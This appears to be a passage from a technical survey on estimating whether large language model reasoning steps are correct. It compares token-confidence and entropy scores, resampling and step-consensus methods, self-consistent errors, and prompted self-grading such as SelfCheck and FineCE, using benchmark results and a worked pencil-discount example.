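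Sampling more traces per problem has limited benefit because λ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of problems when every problem has the same number of traces. With 30 problems, λ is at most 0.033, even with thousands of traces per problem.

Fu and colleagues plot confidence for correct and incorrect traces on HMMT25, pooling all 30 problems, and observe that tail and bottom 10% confidence separate the two groups better than average confidence does. Differences in difficulty between problems could produce much of that separation. Their voting results are better evidence about individual attempts because each vote compares traces of the same problem.

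Voting is still an indirect test of how well a score separates right responses from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with four wrong responses that share an answer and score 1 each, and one right response that scores 2. The score ranks the right response above every wrong one, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2.

Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. On about 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a measure of difficulty that ignored the trace reached 0.873. He also tested whether signals from the first 512 tokens, including entropy, improved predictions based on the question and the identity of the model. On 17 held-out problems attempted by two small models, AUROC was 0.83 without the signals and 0.85 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so this small test showed no clear benefit but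 doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking on the same responses, using five models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For each response, they averaged one of four scores over all tokens: token confidence, negative entropy, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the *logit gap*, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Within each question, they computed the AUROC for separating right from wrong responses. Between questions, they measured how often the question with the higher average score also had the higher accuracy.

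For every model, all four scores ranked questions better than they ranked responses to the same question. How well they ranked responses depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4-E4B did comparatively well on both tests, while GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance within questions on all four scores. For both Qwen models and the larger Gemma model, token confidence and the logit gap worked better than the other two scores, which were near or below chance within questions.

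The ranking is weak partly because an average over tokens also depends on how a trace is written. Zhou and colleagues found higher confidence on mathematical symbols and the later pieces of words, a pattern similar to that in the earlier work on token entropy. A trace with more equations can therefore get a higher average than one with more explanation, regardless of which is right. Removing the later pieces of words didn't consistently improve the rankings.

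Zhou and colleagues found that token confidence indicated a question's difficulty early in the response, but indicated whether the response was right mainly near the end. They used early confidence to decide how many responses to sample for each question, and late confidence to weight the votes. The method reached 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for majority voting with 256 responses per question, and generated 82% fewer tokens. Most of the benefit was the reduction in tokens, and the effect of weighting the votes varied by model.

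### The shape of uncertainty over time

Other measures track how uncertainty changes during a trace. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, stopped each trace after every step, sampled five completions, and computed the entropy of their final answers. This uses the token entropy formula, but replaces each token's probability with the share of completions that end in each answer. Zhao calls a trace *monotone* if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. In the pencil problem, suppose all five completions from Step 2 reach 27, but four of the five from Step 3 reach 45. Entropy rises from 0 to 0.50, so the trace isn't monotone. If all five completions from Step 3 reached 45, entropy would stay at 0 and wouldn't reveal the error.

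Zhao's first test used one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 221 monotone traces were right 68.8% of the time and the other 79 were right 46.8% of the time. The total fall in entropy from start to finish had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). The pattern also appeared in larger tests:

| Test | Problems | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other traces |
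|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first test | 300 | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K, full set | 1,319 | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 300 | 72.3% | 37.6% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain. When Zhao repeated the procedure with three random seeds, the average gap was only 9.1 points. Overall accuracy on GSM8K was 63% in the first test but about 90% on the full set. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of 300 problems, so something else about the two runs probably differed.

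Each problem has only one trace, so these results compare traces from different problems. An easy problem may produce both steady agreement and a right answer. Zhao found that monotonicity still predicted correctness after adjusting for question length, trace length and agreement among three sampled answers, but these are imperfect measures of difficulty. Agreement among three full answers was also slightly better than monotonicity at choosing which problems to answer. When each method answered 73.7% of the problems, accuracy was 70.6% using agreement and 68.8% using monotonicity.

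Zhao also reports that token log-probabilities become less well calibrated to the correctness of the final answer as a trace goes on, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Calibration to the correctness of each step was not measured. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the first-step scores for all 300 problems lay between 0.802 and 0.818. Since 63% of the answers were right, a constant score of 0.81 would give an ECE of 0.18, close to the reported 0.186. Only longer traces have an eighth step, and they may belong to harder problems, which would raise ECE even if the scores stayed the same. Zhao describes the rise as steady, but the reported rank correlation between depth and ECE is 0.27, and a steady rise would give 1.

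*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a trace by its sudden falls in token entropy. The score adds up every drop from one token to the next, ignoring very small ones, and divides the total by the logarithm of the trace's length. On AIME 2024, correct traces had larger and more frequent drops than incorrect ones. The paper shows this with curves pooled across problems and reports no AUROC, so problem difficulty could again explain part of the difference.

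Drops in entropy can add up to a large total without entropy falling overall, because entropy also rises between drops. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements, the total rise was about equal to the total drop, so the score mostly reflects how much entropy fluctuates. They use the score in training as a bonus for traces already known to have the right answer, and they caution that a drop doesn't show that a step is valid.

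*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests the shape of the entropy curve on attempts at the same problem. It computes the average token entropy of each step and rescales the values within each trace to run from 0 to 1. *Global* unevenness is the variance of the rescaled values. *Local* unevenness is the number of jumps between neighbouring steps that are more than three standard deviations from the average change. Because of the rescaling, both measures depend only on the curve's shape, so a trace with low entropy throughout can score the same as one with high entropy.

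The experiment covered three models and four mathematics benchmarks. It sampled five traces per problem, used each measure to pick one, and repeated this with three random seeds. Picking the trace with the fewest jumps beat self-certainty in nine of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, tied in one and lost in two. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, average accuracy was 40%. Picking by self-certainty raised it to 48%, by highest global variance to 52%, and by fewest jumps to 53%. The best traces thus tended to change smoothly from step to step but vary a lot overall, often with early exploration followed by a long decline in entropy.

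These results within problems are encouraging, but the competition sets are small. On MinervaMath, a larger set, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps beat average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Self-certainty also did better than the fewest-jumps rule on AIME 2025 for two smaller Qwen3 models, with 73% accuracy against 69% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) takes a different approach, letting earlier steps affect the confidence of later ones. It uses attention between steps to estimate how closely they are related in meaning, and a recurrent mechanism to carry past confidence forward. In the failed pencil trace, the model writes the last step, "The answer is 45", with high confidence. Such a method could lower that step's confidence if the model had low confidence when it added the discount. If the model was confident about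 the addition too, the method would lower it very little.

### Learning from the confidence curve

Liu, Liu and Ran trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict from confidence values whether a trace ends in the right answer, instead of choosing a formula in advance. Its only input is the token confidence of up to the last 2,048 tokens, so it isn't given the question, the reasoning or the answer. They used 1,200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with 128 traces per question, and kept 300 questions per dataset for testing.

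NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence on all three benchmarks, and parts of the confidence curve near the end were generally the most informative. The AUROC pools traces from all the test questions, so at most about one pair of traces in 300 compares attempts at the same question. Keeping training and test questions separate prevents the network from memorizing particular questions, but it can still learn what confidence looks like on hard questions.

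Voting is a more direct test, and the gains were small. Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions, these gains amount to about two, one and two more correct answers, respectively. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf was only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

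### Confidence in the least likely tokens

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a trace by taking the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averaging those probabilities. Unlike a sliding window, this works even if the unlikely tokens are scattered through the trace.

They chose the 10% cut-off because it gave the greatest average separation between correct and incorrect traces. But they used the absolute size of each separation, so a model that was more confident in its wrong traces also added to the average. They report one such reversal, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

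Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from nine models on six benchmarks, and pooled all the traces for each model and benchmark before ranking them. For six of the models, the top 10% of traces were more accurate than the top 50%. For the other three they were less accurate:

| Model | Accuracy, top 50% by confidence | Accuracy, top 10% by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.8% | 70.2% |
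| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The ranking pools traces from different problems, so these figures reflect differences between problems as well as differences between attempts at the same problem. Pathak and colleagues checked whether the filter mainly selected traces from easy problems. On MATH-500, the hardest of five levels made up 26.8% of the problems and 21.2% of the selected traces, so the filter favoured easier problems only moderately.

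They also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning in the selected traces. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the average grade fell from 81.5 out of 100 in the most confident 50% of traces to 69.7 in the most confident 10%. Many of its most confident traces contained a short solution followed by repeated text. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict, so confidence rises even though the reasoning has stopped.

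## Is a step more likely to be right if it reappears when the model samples again?

One way to score a step is to run the model on the problem again and check whether it writes the same step. This needs only the text of the traces, not token probabilities, so it also works for closed models. In tests, steps that match other traces tend to be right more often, especially when those traces have correct final answers. The method is weaker without known answers, because a mistake that the model makes every time will also match.

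### Resampling from a fixed prefix

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score a step by keeping the text before it and sampling what comes next:

1. Keep the problem and all the steps before the one to be scored, and delete the rest.
2. Have the model write 10 continuations from that point, each up to 200 tokens long.
3. Ask a small language model whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, yes or no.
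4. Divide the number of "yes" answers by 10.

Unlike rollouts, these continuations start before the step and the comparison is with the step itself, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

Step 3 of the failed pencil trace is "36 + 9 = 45". To score it, the model samples ten continuations from the step before, "25% of 36 is 9". Suppose nine subtract the discount and one adds it. Step 3 then scores 0.1, which correctly marks it as suspect. For the next step, the model continues from a prefix that includes the mistake. If six of ten continuations conclude that the answer is 45 and four correct the error, "The answer is 45" scores 0.6 and the correction, "36 − 9 = 27", scores 0.4. The score measures how typical a step is given the steps before it, even when those steps are wrong.

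Ten samples also give a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations would agree with a step, the standard error of its score is about 0.16.

The wording of the judge's question also matters, because a continuation can be consistent with a step without repeating it. Belkhiter and colleagues measured 28 tokens per step for one model, and at that rate a 200-token continuation covers about seven steps. It may reach the original step late, or it may never reach the step but still not contradict it.

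To limit computation, Gani and colleagues score at most 20 steps per trace and average the results. They always include the first and last steps and sample the others uniformly. As a check, they scored up to 100 steps per trace and repeatedly drew 20 of them, which barely changed the dataset averages. This supports using 20 steps to compare datasets or models, but not to find errors. In a trace of 469 steps, 20 steps are about 4%, so a single wrong step would usually go unscored.

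### Matching steps across whole traces

The alternative is to sample several complete traces and check whether each step in one has a counterpart in the others. A mistake in one trace then can't influence the others. But correct traces can solve a problem in different ways. One solution to the pencil problem might discount each pencil first (3 − 0.75 = 2.25) and then multiply by 12. The number 36 never appears in that solution, so the valid step "12 × 3 = 36" has no counterpart there.

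To detect unreliable responses, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) extract the essential steps from each trace and compare them across traces (*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*). They combine the consistency of these steps with the entropy of the final answers, the fit between reasoning and answer, and the internal coherence of the reasoning. The comparison of steps therefore contributes to a judgment of the whole response.

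Both procedures need a way to decide whether two steps mean the same thing. An embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures the steps' similarity. This is fast, but "36 + 9 = 45" and "36 − 9 = 27" may be rated very similar because they share a topic and most of their symbols. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that a step can share a topic with an earlier one yet advance the solution, or repeat an earlier check in different words. They trained an embedding model on reasoning steps to distinguish progress from repetition.

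An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Requiring entailment in both directions is a stricter test than similarity. For example, "the discount is 9 pounds" entails "there is a discount", but not the reverse. A judge model, which Gani and colleagues use, can handle more flexible questions, but its output depends on how the question is phrased.

*Semantic entropy* uses such groupings to measure uncertainty about meaning. Researchers developed it for answers. They sample several, group those that mean the same thing, and apply the token entropy formula to the groups' probabilities. The same calculation works for continuations of a step. In the pencil example, groups of nine and one give an entropy of 0.33. This number describes a point in the trace, so the wrong addition and the right subtraction would both get 0.33. The share of agreeing continuations distinguishes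 them, at 0.1 for the addition and 0.9 for the subtraction.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* applies semantic entropy to a judge instead. The judging model writes several explanations of whether a step is wrong, and the method computes the entropy of the verdicts, ignoring differences between the explanations. High entropy means the judge is unsure about the step, whether or not the model that wrote the step was unsure.

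### Consensus among correct traces

Liu and colleagues, whose tests of token scores appeared earlier, developed two methods that compare a step with traces whose final answers are right. Both start from the *information bottleneck* principle, which looks for a compressed version Z of a trace X that minimizes

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

Here I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), Y is correctness, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The aim is to keep as few steps as possible without losing those that are informative about a correct answer. Nobody can compute this directly, so both methods assume that the informative steps are the ones that correct traces share.

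**NIBS** needs no training. It compares a step with every step of a correct trace, takes either the highest or the average similarity, and then averages over all the correct traces:

score(step) = average over correct traces S of Agg{sim(step, s′) : s′ in S}

Similarity (sim) comes from embeddings or an entailment model, and Agg is the maximum or the mean. Suppose four correct traces solve the pencil problem, three by computing the full price first and one by discounting each pencil first. If a close match counts 0.9 and anything else 0.1, then using the mean, "12 × 3 = 36" scores 0.7 and "36 + 9 = 45" scores 0.1. The valid but less common step "3 − 0.75 = 2.25" scores 0.3.

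**GIBS** also considers how steps depend on each other. It treats each trace as a graph in which intermediate results are nodes and the operations that produce them are edges. For each correct trace, it uses an entailment model to find the largest part that the two graphs have in common. Every step then gets a target:

m = (correct traces whose common part includes the step) / (all correct traces)

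A small neural network learns to predict m from the text of a step and its place in the graph. The training loss is H(p) + λ CE(p, m), where p is the predicted score. The cross-entropy term CE pulls p towards m, the entropy term H pushes p towards 0 or 1, and λ sets the weight of CE relative to H.

After training on 2,000 graphs, the network can score a new trace in one pass, without more samples or an answer label. GIBS therefore predicts whether a step would appear in correct traces, rather than sampling traces to check. On GSM8K, explicit graph matching had an AUROC of 0.77 and took 19 hours, while the network reached 0.79 in about three minutes.

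The table compares the AUROC of token entropy, NIBS with the highest similarity, and GIBS.

| Dataset | Model | Token entropy | NIBS, embeddings | NIBS, entailment | GIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
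| MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| MATH | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MoreHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| MoreHopQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MoreHopQA | Phi-4-reasoning | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The method of judging agreement makes a large difference. Matching by embeddings was worse than guessing in eight of the nine settings, while matching by entailment beat token entropy in seven. GIBS beat token entropy in every setting, but its results on MATH were modest. Its scores are also poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41, possibly in part because one term pushes them towards 0 or 1.

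Human labels give stronger evidence that shared steps tend to be right. On the solutions that Lightman and colleagues had people label, NIBS with average entailment reached an AUROC of 0.82. GIBS reached only 0.66, probably because these solutions don't record which steps depend on which, so each graph was a chain of sentences.

Liu and colleagues also had people look for the error in 50 wrong MoreHopQA traces from each of two models. The step people identified had the lowest GIBS score in 40 traces from the DeepSeek model and 30 from Phi-4-reasoning. GIBS's advantage over entropy shrank when only the first error in each trace counted. GIBS then scored 0.62 for Llama, 0.79 for DeepSeek and 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning, where entropy also scored 0.68.

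### When nobody knows the right answer

These results depend on knowing which traces reached the right answer, at least when building the consensus. A user with a new kind of problem usually doesn't know that. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried building the consensus on MoreHopQA from all the traces, or only from those that gave the majority answer.

| Source of consensus | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
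|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Traces with the majority answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Traces with the right answer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Using all the traces works badly because a mistake shared by many traces then counts as consensus. Majority answers worked almost as well as known answers for the two stronger models. About 80% of Phi-4-reasoning's traces with the majority answer were correct by the true labels, compared with only about 28% of Llama's. Llama's score of 0.57 is barely above token entropy's 0.55, and token entropy needs no extra samples.

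The number of traces also matters. With known answers, GIBS scored 0.60 for Phi-4-reasoning when it used 5 or 10 traces per question, the same as entropy. Its score rose to 0.66 with 15 traces, but only to 0.67 with 25.

The scores can also help a model correct itself. Liu and colleagues let models retry MoreHopQA questions they had answered wrongly. For some attempts, the researchers told the model only that its answer was wrong, and for others they also showed it the low-scoring steps. One question required the palindrome closest to the year a magazine's publisher was founded, but the model had used the year the magazine itself was founded. It corrected this error only after the feedback identified the faulty steps.

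Showing the steps raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5%. But the prompt with step scores also included instructions to avoid the flagged steps and give a different answer. The simpler prompt didn't, so some of the gain may come from those instructions. Both prompts also require knowing that the answer was wrong.

### Different scores for the same trace

Gani and colleagues tested whether a model's wording matches its confidence by computing three scores on the same traces: their resampling score, token confidence rescaled from 0 to 1, and Recurrent Confidence Chain, which draws on hidden states (the model's internal values for each token). The table shows averages over five datasets for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-8B and QwQ-32B.

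| Model | Token confidence | Hidden-state score | Resampling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

DeepSeek-8B is the more confident model when measured by token confidence, but QwQ-32B is more confident according to the hidden-state score and resampling. On one legal question that QwQ-32B answered correctly, its trace scored 0.68 on token confidence, 0.73 on the hidden-state score and 0.88 on resampling. The three scales differ, so the gaps within a single trace are hard to interpret, but this can't explain why the order of the models changes. Across traces, token confidence also had a correlation of 0.63 with how assertive the wording was, compared with 0.10 for resampling.

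These comparisons suggest that the resampling score is only loosely related to accuracy. DeepSeek-8B solved 63% of its AIME problems but only 6% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, while its average resampling score fell only from 0.73 to 0.65. The comparisons don't show which score is best at finding wrong steps, because the study didn't label steps as right or wrong.

One of their examples shows how a simple misreading can be easier to reproduce than a long, careful argument. In a short story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. The right answer is the cabin, where the logbook belongs. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, chose the dashboard and got a resampling score of 1.000. DeepSeek-8B wrote 147 steps, chose the cabin and got 0.535.

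### Mistakes that reappear

There is good evidence that right answers reappear more often than wrong ones when a model samples again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again and checked whether the final answer was the same. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on a 2026 mathematics competition, right answers reappeared 88% of the time and wrong ones 48%.

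Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, which avoids mixing easy and hard questions. The AUROC of their score ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, and it beat token confidence and other methods in 15 of the 20 combinations. However, the comparison concerns final answers, and a wrong answer that comes back 48% of the time is common.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the most extreme case, wrong answers that the model gives every time, which they call *self-consistent errors*. They took the model's answer at temperature zero, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers entailed one another. Their tests used short factual questions about science and trivia. As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families got larger, errors that varied between samples became much less common,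 while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

For four models on two datasets, semantic entropy separated right answers from errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the range was 0.36 to 0.54. Much of that drop follows from the definition, because entropy is close to zero when every sample means the same thing, so a right answer with slightly more variation looks less reliable. Average token log-probability doesn't use agreement, so it is more telling that its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

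Models that reason at length may be more prone to repeating an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights were identical. For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong answers agree:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them are a. If five attempts at the pencil problem are wrong, and four of the answers are 45 and one is 36, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

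Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Models also gave fewer wrong answers with reasoning, so they failed on different problems with and without it. When Althoubi kept only problems that had at least two errors in both modes, C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

Difficulty also matters, because a model can be consistently wrong on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined models that take a series of actions to complete a task. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes, leaving roughly 36 consistent failures.

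Whether agreement across samples predicts errors better than token probabilities do depends on which errors a study includes. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covered only answers that the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement was nearly useless for these, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another, while token entropy reached 0.69 and 0.73. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) covered a full set of 198 science questions and found that agreement predicted failures much better than the uncertainty of a single trace. Combining the two improved predictions slightly for all three models, though the set was too small to be sure of each gain. Agreement thus seems most useful when the model's answers vary.

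Tan and colleagues propose using a second model, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their method trains one small classifier on the hidden states of the model that answered and another on those of a second model that reads the answer, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 in all eight settings. The classifiers need labelled answers for training, and the study didn't test single reasoning steps.

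A second model doesn't help much with the opposite problem, a valid step that scores low because it is unusual. Liu and colleagues found that 15% to 22% of the steps in the lowest fifth of GIBS scores were correct, so most of the flagged steps were wrong. But someone checking an original solution needs to know how many of the unusual correct steps were flagged, and this result doesn't show that.

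### The cost in samples

Under Gani and colleagues' limits, resampling a single trace can take 40,000 tokens and 200 calls to the judge. Without their cap of 20 steps, a trace of 469 steps could take 938,000 tokens.

Matching whole traces requires about 20 traces per question, and the number of step comparisons grows with the square of trace length. Matching a ten-step trace against 19 others of the same length takes 1,900 comparisons. If each trace has 469 steps, it takes about 4.2 million. GIBS avoids this work when it scores a new trace, but only after training on traces with known answers.

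Iwase and colleagues' method uses much less compute because it rewrites only the end of each trace, and only once. When its scores were used to weight votes, it typically matched the best accuracy of majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. But it scores only final answers, so it can't identify which step went wrong.

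## Can a language model grade reasoning steps when asked?

A user can prompt a language model to judge whether a step is right. This takes no training and works with closed models. In tests, models find more errors when they write a critique before giving a verdict. The confidence scores they give their own steps are weak evidence of whether those steps are right. Models also miss many of their own mistakes, although some of those are hard for any grader to catch.

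### Three ways of asking

A prompt can ask the model to divide a problem into steps and, as it solves each one, write its confidence that the step is correct as a percentage. In the failed pencil trace, the model might write "36 + 9 = 45, confidence 95%". *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a prompt, called Multi-Step, as a baseline for its own method.

Another prompt asks a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, calculate it for whole answers:

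c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. On MATH problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.54 for Llama-3-8B. Yeom and colleagues then trained each model both to solve problems and to judge its own right and wrong answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.80 and 0.60. In the earlier tests by Liu and colleagues, a similar score for single steps was no better than guessing.

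The third approach asks the model for a written critique and then a verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a setup in which the model checks each step in writing, then gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none.

Writing a critique tends to uncover more errors but also cause more false alarms. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Qwen2-Math-72B judged steps with and without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 0.838 to 0.774 but raised its F1 score, which measures how well it detects errors, from 0.352 to 0.400. Without reasoning, the model mostly answered "no error", which is usually right because most steps are sound.

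In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) compared prompts on 2,186 traces from five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. A model had to name the first wrong step exactly, or report that there was none. GPT-4 succeeded 39.8% of the time when it saw the whole trace and answered once, 52.9% when it gave a yes or no for each step, and 43.4% when it wrote out a check of each step. The written checks raised its accuracy on shuffled objects from 65% to 91% and lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

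Tyen and colleagues also found that accuracy on flawless traces fell as the prompts required more output. They suggest that every call to the model adds a chance of a false alarm. If a grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, it will report an error in about 10% of flawless 10-step traces and 99% of flawless 469-step traces.

Newer models respond differently to the same choice of prompt. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on solutions to recent olympiad problems, in which mathematicians had labelled 1,860 steps. It asked graders either to find the first wrong step or to judge every step, in which case the first step judged wrong counted as the first error. It scored them by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawless solutions and on flawed ones. Asking about every step raised balanced F1 from 52 to 63 for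 Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70 to 76 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 45 to 34 for the smaller Seed-OSS-36B.

Pandit and colleagues also found that writing longer critiques helped more than generating more of them. When gpt-oss-120B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its balanced F1 for single steps rose from 61 to 75. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort critiques brought almost no improvement.

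### SelfCheck: redo the step, then compare

In 2023, asking a model directly whether a solution was right gave almost no information. GPT-3.5 approved 98% of right solutions to GSM8K problems and 98% of wrong ones. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, therefore had the model solve each step again, using four separate prompts:

1. Show the model the question and the steps so far, and ask what the current step is trying to do.
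2. Ask which earlier steps and which facts in the question the step relies on.
3. Give the model only that goal and those premises, and have it carry out the step without seeing the original.
4. Ask whether the new version supports the original step, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

Miao and colleagues give three reasons for preferring this to direct questioning. A direct check requires the model to understand the step, find its premises and judge its correctness at the same time. Training data also contains far more text that solves problems than text that checks solutions. Finally, a model that checks its own step is likely to repeat its original error, so the researchers wanted the second attempt to be as independent of the first as possible.

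The new attempt is not fully independent of the original step, because the description of the goal comes from that step. For "36 + 9 = 45" in the pencil problem, if the model describes the goal as "find the price after the discount", the new attempt should give 27 and expose the mistake. If it describes the goal as "add the discount to the full price", the new attempt will give 45 and support the error. SelfCheck is therefore better suited to catching mistakes in carrying out a plan than mistakes in the plan itself.

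SelfCheck turns the results into a confidence for the whole trace:

w = 2σ(−a − 0.3b)

Here a is the number of contradictions, b is the number of "not directly related" results, and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. A trace with no failed checks scores 1, and a single contradiction lowers the score to 0.54. Passed checks add nothing, so having more steps doesn't raise a trace's score.

Miao and colleagues sampled two GPT-3.5 answers per question and used w to weight their votes. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 59.2% with majority voting to 64.6% with weighted voting. With only two answers, majority voting picks at random whenever they differ. The figures imply that SelfCheck picked the right answer in about 70% of the cases where exactly one was right.

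Regeneration itself accounted for only part of the benefit. On 100 MathQA questions, Miao and colleagues measured the average of the accuracy on right solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One question about the whole solution | 55.0% |
| One question about each step | 57.2% |
| Select the premises, then ask about errors | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example | 64.2% |
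| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

Selecting the premises and asking about specific kinds of error added about six points. Regenerating the step added another 2.5 to 3.6 points, a small difference on a 100-question test.

Later results weaken the case against direct questions. In tests by Tyen and colleagues, GPT-4 did best overall when asked a plain yes-or-no question about each step. Many of the models that Pandit and colleagues tested still approved nearly every step, but GPT-5 recognized 79% of wrong steps and 94% of right ones without regenerating anything.

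### FineCE: training a model to state its confidence

Han and colleagues took another route and trained models to write better numbers. Their method, FineCE, defines confidence at any point in a trace as the chance that the same model will reach the right final answer from there, which is the prefix success probability. They build the training targets by sampling:

1. Sample 30 answers to a question. The share that are right becomes the target for the question alone.
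2. Cut those answers short and group the fragments by meaning. Keep one representative fragment from each group.
3. Sample 30 continuations from each representative. The share that reach the right answer becomes the target for that fragment.
4. Cut the new continuations short, keep the most typical one and repeat.
5. Give complete answers a target of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong.

With three rounds of cutting, continuing every fragment would take about 838,000 samples per question. Using five groups of fragments reduces this to 480. Each target is still an estimate, and when the true chance is one half, 30 samples give a standard error of about 0.09.

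The model then learns to read a question with a partial answer and write a number such as "0.9". Like any estimate of prefix success, this number doesn't measure whether the latest step is valid.

The table shows averages over each trace for Qwen2.5-7B. LeCo is the method based on token probabilities that Liu and colleagues also tested.

| Dataset | Multi-Step AUROC | LeCo AUROC | FineCE AUROC | Multi-Step ECE | FineCE ECE |
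|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
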